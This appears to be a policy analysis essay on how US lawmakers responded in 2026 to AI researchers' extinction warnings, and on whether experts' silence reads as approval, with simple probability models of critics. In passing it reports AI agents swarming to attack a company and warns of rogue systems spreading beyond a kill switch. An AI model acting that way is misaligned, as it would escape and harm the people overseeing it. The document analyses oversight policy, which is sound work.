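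Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, described more surprise than any other lawmaker, but it dated from the year before. He said on television that Coxon's posts were "highly concerning" and reminded him of an interview on his own podcast, when he had asked Musk for the odds that AI destroys humanity. Musk answered "10-20%", and Cruz remembered thinking, "holy crap". So Cruz knew before Coxon's posts that the head of one AI company thought disaster quite possible. Coxon may have made Cruz take the danger more seriously, or given him a reason to talk about it, but Cruz can't have been assuming that everyone who builds AI was content.

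Coxon insisted in his posts that this wasn't a marketing stunt, and said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. His posts, which millions of people read, repeated the complaint of 2023 and 2025 and practically invited lawmakers to discuss it. Sanders came closest to doing so when he used the word "admit", which suggests that he thought the labs' staff were reluctantly conceding something. But he had accused labs of acting in bad faith a month earlier, so he hadn't been reading their reticence as reassurance.

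Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, offered a simpler explanation in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher," he said. If he was right, a public letter with more than 1,100 signatures had failed to reach most politicians six weeks earlier. That would mean d, the chance in the earlier model that an objection reaches the official, was low even when the labs' own leaders had signed the objection. Silverman was giving his impression of other people's thoughts, though, and didn't say how he had formed it.

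Some officials sought to hear from more experts and insiders. Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. In New York, the City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, urged AI whistleblowers to testify and asked Coxon to appear at a hearing on 5 October, as The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports. Menin evidently suspected that other insiders had concerns they hadn't voiced, so she wasn't reading their silence as approval. But she made her appeal after Coxon had shown that at least one insider had such concerns.

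### Trump, Johnson and conflicting advice

Trump, one of the officials best placed to speed up or block a federal law, was not persuaded. On 10 September he said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and worried instead about losing to China, according to The Indian Express's *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. Four days later he called the fears a "hoax". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, so the lab chiefs' calls for restraint seem to have made him more suspicious.

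Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was milder, calling AI a very important issue that needed some guardrails but "not one that we can rush into". In The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, he warned that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China. He wanted to bring the companies together for a meeting instead. The House was due to leave for the election campaign that week, and Johnson cancelled a day of votes so the recess began early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

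Neither man defended his position by saying that experts approved of the labs or had failed to object. Both talked about China and American innovation, and they kept to those arguments after researchers and chief executives had spoken about as plainly as campaigners could want. The earlier silence may have affected their beliefs, but ending it did not change what they were willing to do.

Officials who did want to act heard conflicting advice. On 13 September Coxon told NBC that he preferred to let the labs regulate themselves for now, while Congress worked on something longer-term. He thought their leaders were "completely genuine" about wanting to slow down. He also warned that rogue AI systems might soon spread too widely for a kill switch to stop them. Three days later, the groups that wrote to the Senate asked for a framework in which the government, "not AI companies", sets the rules.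 Their signatories included Kokotajlo, the Future of Life Institute and the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nanda had predicted "a mess of disagreement" if more people spoke up, and these people disagreed even though they were all alarmed.

### What became of the bills

On 10 September, a bipartisan Senate bill looked likely within days (Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By 14 September, those involved in the talks clearly disagreed. OpenAI was the most supportive, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical. The safety groups thought the negotiations might let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu (2026), *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). On 29 September, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat working with him, said the talks had stalled and no committee would act before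 the election (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Two months later, Congress had passed none of the main proposals. "Markup" in this table means a session where a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

| Proposal | What it would do | When it began | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protect people at AI companies who report dangers | May 2025 | No markup in the House |
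| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous work | July 2026, from a June draft | One of its two lead authors was rewriting it, and the other hadn't agreed to the changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut down their systems | 23 July | In a House committee |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz's bill | Deal with catastrophic risks, including through testing with government experts | Under way by late July | No agreement, and Cruz was looking to the next Congress |
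| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Announced 3 September | Introduced but not passed |
| American AI Security Act | Require a government review before a powerful model's release | Announced 18 September | Introduced 10 November and sent to committees |

Five of the six proposals were public or under way before Coxon resigned. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told Reuters in late July that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while", according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. So the September warnings mostly drew attention to existing proposals.

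Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House members from both parties then launched a caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. House Democratic committee leaders also asked five labs to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. If the labs comply, members would have something like the fire alarm that McCubbins and Schwartz described. But Trump can still veto bills, most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats disagree about what they want.

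Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, said in late November that House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill from that summer before 3 January, when the new Congress would meet (Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026)).

### Incidents, publicity and an election

The timing suggests that Coxon's posts set off the September reaction. The Hugging Face attack had been public for seven weeks by then, and the review of it for almost two weeks, yet dozens of members called for urgent action in the three days after he resigned. But other news also came out in those three days. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, and Anthropic published a detailed report on its own agents' hacking incidents. The House was also about to return from its summer recess, so members had reason to think about what to do next.

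When lawmakers explained their reasons at more length, they relied mainly on the incidents. The ten House members cited the METR and Redwood review as evidence and called the incidents "warning shots". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that attacks by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such systems could do. If the experts' silence had caused those doubts, the senators would probably have credited the experts with removing them. The coalition that wrote to the Senate cited both "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts", but its members were advocates rather than officials.

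Incidents had also prompted some lawmakers to act before Coxon spoke. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 24 August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was already asking for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing AI systems because of the attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

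The experts' work mattered as well as the incidents. Officials knew that 700 agents had taken part because METR and Redwood had examined the records and published what they found. The House members then made the criticism themselves, writing that the country could not rely on "clearly risky testing protocols". METR's finding about the agents' behaviour gave these lawmakers more to quote than a general warning would have.

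The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the effect of speaking out, because most officials heard Coxon's warning through the publicity. Cruz discussed the posts on a daytime talk show, and the musician Sheryl Crow wrote about them on Instagram. A member who posted about AI that week may have changed her mind about the danger, or she may have expected voters to ask her about it. We can't tell which from the reports, because she would give a journalist the same quotation in either case.

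The election gave members another reason to speak. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Axios that Republicans "should be ashamed that they did absolutely nothing the last four years". Chris Murphy of Connecticut, who accused the companies of racing to build "a death machine", was a possible presidential candidate, as was Kelly. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The pollsters asked about the two together, and many communities were fighting data centers over electricity and water, so the figure is weak evidence that voters feared extinction.

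### The "Right to Warn" letter of 2024

An earlier warning from lab staff gives some idea of what happens when there is no attack in the news. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They listed human extinction among the possible dangers, but their requests were about speech. They asked labs to drop agreements that forbid criticism and to stop retaliating against staff who raise concerns.

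Grassley's letter to OpenAI and his later whistleblower bill, Congress's most visible response, were similarly narrow. Press reports on OpenAI's exit agreements may have prompted them as much as the staff letter did. Nothing like the scramble of September 2026 followed the staff letter or the February 2026 resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and wrote on resigning that the "world is in peril". Reuters likewise judged that Coxon drew a broader reaction than staff who had spoken before him.

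Warnings seem to spread further when something has recently gone wrong. An official who has just read about hundreds of AI agents attacking a company has less reason to dismiss a researcher as a crank or a salesman. But the cases differ in too many ways to isolate that effect. Coxon's warning that everyone could die was much easier to repeat than the 2024 letter's points about employment terms. Between the letter and the posts, AI systems had also become far more capable, and many more members of Congress had heard of the problem.

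### Two explanations for the same reaction

Even if hearing from lab staff and experts did change some officials' minds in September, that wouldn't show that those officials had been reading silence as approval. Officials who had never thought about the experts would also have reacted.

Imagine two officials who would each put the chance that a researcher approves of her lab's course at 50%. The first follows AI closely and notices that she hasn't objected. He thinks only 30% of those who disapprove would stay silent, so he raises his estimate to 77%. The second has never heard of her and infers nothing. She then resigns and calls the lab reckless, and both officials conclude that she disapproves. The first official's estimate falls by 77 points and the second's by 50. Only 27 of the first official's 77 points reverse what he had inferred from her silence. An observer who sees that both officials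 are alarmed can't tell which one had taken her silence as a sign of approval, because nobody asked either of them beforehand.

The averaging rule applies only to someone who is watching for evidence, so it doesn't settle the question. The second official wasn't listening for objections, so their absence never lowered his concern. A third official might not change his beliefs at all. Lieu's phrase "exhibit number 739" suggests that he already had many reasons to support his bill and was glad to have another to show his colleagues.

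Only officials who follow the labs can notice that particular experts are quiet, so if they had been reading the silence as approval, Coxon should have startled them the most. If most officials were unaware of the issue, the biggest change should have come from newcomers. Reuters' account fits the second explanation better, since Reuters singled out lawmakers who rarely press the subject, while those with a record on AI mostly took Coxon as confirmation.

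That favours unawareness as the explanation for most of Congress, but only modestly. Lawmakers who were already alarmed could not become much more so, and one who had been telling colleagues that the experts seemed satisfied would have had good reason not to admit it. Journalists covering reactions to Coxon also quoted elected politicians rather than the Commerce Department's AI safety researchers or other civil servants who deal with labs every week. Those officials are the most likely to have known who was silent.

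## Can experts hold back from criticism without seeming to approve?

Experts who can't or won't criticize a lab can still tell officials how to interpret their silence, sometimes in a single sentence. This only helps with officials who would have noticed the silence, and most of the evidence on how those officials would respond is indirect.

### Rules and disclaimers

If an organization publishes a policy of taking no positions and always keeps to it, an official who knows the policy should infer nothing from its silence. But if a think tank breaks such a policy once to oppose a particularly bad bill, officials can fairly wonder why it stayed quiet about the next one.

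Evaluators have a harder problem, because they publish reports on labs' models and an official may take the testing itself as a sign of approval. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the group tests models to learn what they can do and to try out arrangements for outside evaluation, and accepts no payment. The page lists 15 evaluation reports and labels 12 of them "Partnership". The other three, labeled "No company involvement", all cover Chinese models. Officials can tell from the labels which tests depended on a lab's cooperation, but a lab that wanted to suggest METR was on its side might also choose the word "partnership".

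METR's recent reports include more explicit warnings. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. A reader who knows this has little reason to be reassured if the post doesn't criticize OpenAI.

The companies had no such right over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR still cautioned that "this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability", and it had let any company withdraw silently partway through. It also said that its need for good working relationships affected its judgment calls, such as which redactions to contest, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly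 relevant. METR's account is better evidence that access restrains evaluators than the plausible motive described earlier, although METR stood by its conclusions.

One reader of the summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That reader found the caveat in a footnote, which a busy official might not read. METR's sentence is also about accountability, so an official could accept it and still think METR was happy for the companies to carry on. METR could say more bluntly, "We tested this model and take no view on whether the company should release it." Even then, a lab could truthfully tell a minister that METR had tested its model and leave out the disclaimer.

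### Neutral and conditional positions on bills

An expert group can register as neutral on a bill, or offer to support it if the author makes certain changes. A conditional offer shows the author what to change, as Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047 did, but it goes out of date when the bill is amended. If the author makes only some of the changes and the group says nothing more, officials have to guess whether the group supports the new version.

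Neutrality is easier to misread. If Green-Lowe is right about what congressional staff ask, they mostly want to know who will fight a bill, and a neutral group won't. If the bill would restrain labs, staff might also conclude that the group thinks the danger is small. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post promoting a 2025 statement on superintelligence, reports that most people, including top decision-makers, assume everyone is either for AI or against it. An official who thinks this way will struggle to classify a group that is neutral on a bill but critical of the companies it covers. The group could explain its position in a letter, but the lists in the SB 53 analysis had no heading for neutral groups and didn't include reasons.

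Soares thinks that even supporting a bill can mislead officials if the bill is too mild. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by his institute, MIRI, he asks why people who really believed that everyone would die would propose a bill requiring annual reports. He thinks politicians understood SB 1047 as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry. A friend who helped draft it thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares acknowledges that the evidence fits both views.

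### A standing statement

Soares recommends that researchers repeat their general view whenever they speak in public. In the thread under Bagiński and Buteau's post, he imagined a lab researcher on a podcast about technical work adding a friendly aside that the whole situation is ridiculous and stopping would be better. He compared this to the Roman senator Cato, who supposedly ended his speeches, whatever their subject, with "Carthago delanda est" ("Carthage must be destroyed"). Repetition helps because an official who hears one interview probably hasn't read a forum post from two years earlier.

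Officials can learn from such a statement that the researcher is unhappy with the race, but not what she thinks of a particular framework. Someone who wants a halt may still consider one lab's policy much better than another's, as Soares did when he reviewed the Bletchley policies in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023).

The statement also has to be true. One researcher told Soares that, for someone who puts the risk nearer 25% than 90%, a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse. Such a person couldn't honestly announce "this is ridiculous and should stop" without adding what the movement should ask for. As a loose analogy, the researcher cited Iranian leftists who argued, in some sense correctly, that the Shah's regime should end, but hadn't considered the different ways it might end. People with this view can still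 publish a standing statement, but it will be longer and harder to repeat.

Nanda's worry about lost influence also applies here. The Anthropic employee who favoured a long moratorium wrote that expressing such views inside the company had not caused much trouble, but didn't expect the same at other labs.

### Answering when an official asks

An expert who keeps quiet in public can still answer candidly when an official asks. But this informs only the people in the room, and experts aren't always candid even there. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was along the lines that future AI might help Iran figure out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries about AI systems improving themselves and wiping out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as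 three years. The experts' mild comments had not reassured the official. But Soares tells the story to persuade people to be blunter, and says he isn't free to share all the details of such dinners.

He later suggested that experts give vague answers because they are focused on what they disagree about, such as whether the risk is closer to 25% or 90%, and forget that they agree the situation is reckless. Others in the discussion doubted this, and one thought the main reason was that experts feared their real position would be unpalatable. Either way, a vague answer to a direct question may do more harm than silence, because the official who asked will take it as the expert's real opinion.

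Politicians hold back in much the same way. When Soares and his co-author sought endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised it privately. So politicians, at least, should find it easy to believe that experts can have strong opinions they don't express publicly.

### Faint praise

Experts who don't want to criticize a lab sometimes praise it mildly instead, which can lower an attentive listener's opinion of the lab. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) showed that mild praise can have this effect in an experiment with 95 students at Cardiff University.

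Each student read a fictional application from a boy named James to study mathematics at university, rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place, and then read a reference. Ratings fell when the teacher who had taught James maths throughout his A-levels wrote only that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met James once a term. When the maths teacher first praised his mathematical ability at length, the remark about punctuality raised ratings.

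Students who lowered their ratings pointed to what the reference left out. One explained, "He left out lots of information about his ability." Harris and colleagues argue that this reasoning is sound if the referee would be more likely to leave out James's ability when James lacked it than when he had it. Of the 62 students who read only the weak reference and answered questions about this condition, 58 believed it held. None of the other four lowered their ratings. Harris, Corner and Hahn later developed the same explanation into a more general account in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013).

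The effect should therefore appear when the speaker is well informed, honest and inclined to mention good news. An evaluator who has tested a lab's safeguards may fit that description. Suppose she would call the safeguards adequate 70% of the time if she thought they were, but would call them inadequate only 10% of the time if she thought they weren't. She praises the lab's openness, which she would have done in either case, and gives no verdict on the safeguards. An official who initially saw a 50% chance that she considered them adequate should now lower it to 25%.

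Mild praise from a habitual critic should make it seem more likely that he approves of a lab's safeguards. Suppose he would condemn safeguards he considered inadequate 90% of the time and praise those he considered adequate only 20% of the time. If he compliments the lab's openness but gives no verdict on its safeguards, the chance that he considers them adequate rises from 50% to 89%. A compliment from someone who hasn't examined the safeguards is no evidence either way.

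When experts follow mild praise with a clear reservation, officials don't have to guess what the experts are leaving out. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic was trying its best, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), came with his warning about the missing plan.

But readers have to notice that something is missing. The students knew what a reference for a maths course should contain, but few officials know what a good review of a safety framework contains. If a lab quotes only the compliment from a review, most officials will probably take it as praise.

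Narrow grades can mislead in the same way. A Cambridge team checked companies' policies against the UK government's guide and gave Anthropic 82%, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI safety policies*. Soares would have given every company an F, though he allowed that "some get a much higher F grade than others". An official who saw only the 82% and didn't realize it measured compliance with the government's requests could easily think independent experts were satisfied.

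### The risks of objecting more often

An expert could avoid most of these misunderstandings by objecting whenever she disapproves. But officials, like the leader in Lohmann's model, may discount someone who seems to object to everything. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* summed up Soares's review as "obviously not enough" and called him "the world's toughest crowd". That was a blogger's reaction, and no experiment seems to have tested whether officials discount habitual critics.

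The table shows what a careful official would infer from three kinds of critic if he knew how often each one objects and started out thinking each was equally likely to find a framework acceptable or bad.

| Critic | Objects if she finds it acceptable | Objects if she finds it bad | Chance she finds it bad, after an objection | Chance she finds it acceptable, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
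| Habitual | 90% | 99% | 52% | 91% |
| Selective | 10% | 70% | 88% | 75% |
| Reticent | 1% | 10% | 91% | 52% |

Officials learn almost nothing from the habitual critic's objections, but her silence would stand out. The reticent critic can hold back without seeming to approve, as long as officials know how rarely she speaks. Her objections also carry great weight, but she lets nine out of ten bad frameworks pass without comment. The selective critic objects to most bad frameworks, and officials have good reason to listen to her, but they also have some reason to take her silence as approval.

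METR has begun to build a record of endorsing some company reports and criticizing others. It reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on sabotage risks and agreed with the company's assessment. METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, on the risks of models automating research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion. It later published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. An official who knows that METR gives both kinds of verdict can learn from each, and has more reason to ask what it means when METR gives none.

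Specific objections are also harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and another reporter complained that he had exposed no particular wrongdoing. Dozens of members of Congress reacted to his warning despite its vagueness, but those who explained their reasons at length relied mainly on the summer's incidents.

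More objections also mean more public disputes among experts, which officials may treat as a reason to wait. A comment under an essay by Anton Leicht quotes a historical account of the American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who wanted a ban found they had to support the nuclear deterrent to have any influence. When they used their expertise to argue for the ban, equally qualified scientists disputed its value and feasibility. By this account, the dispute weakened both the case for the ban and the scientists' reputation for objectivity. It didn't prevent all action, since the United States ratified a limited test ban in 1963.

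If an expert always objected to frameworks she disapproved of, officials who knew this could correctly take her silence about any framework she had examined as approval. They might also assume she approved of one she had never read, unless she told them which ones she had skipped. Soares did this in a footnote to his 2023 review, explaining that Inflection was a late addition to the list of companies and that he wouldn't review its policy.
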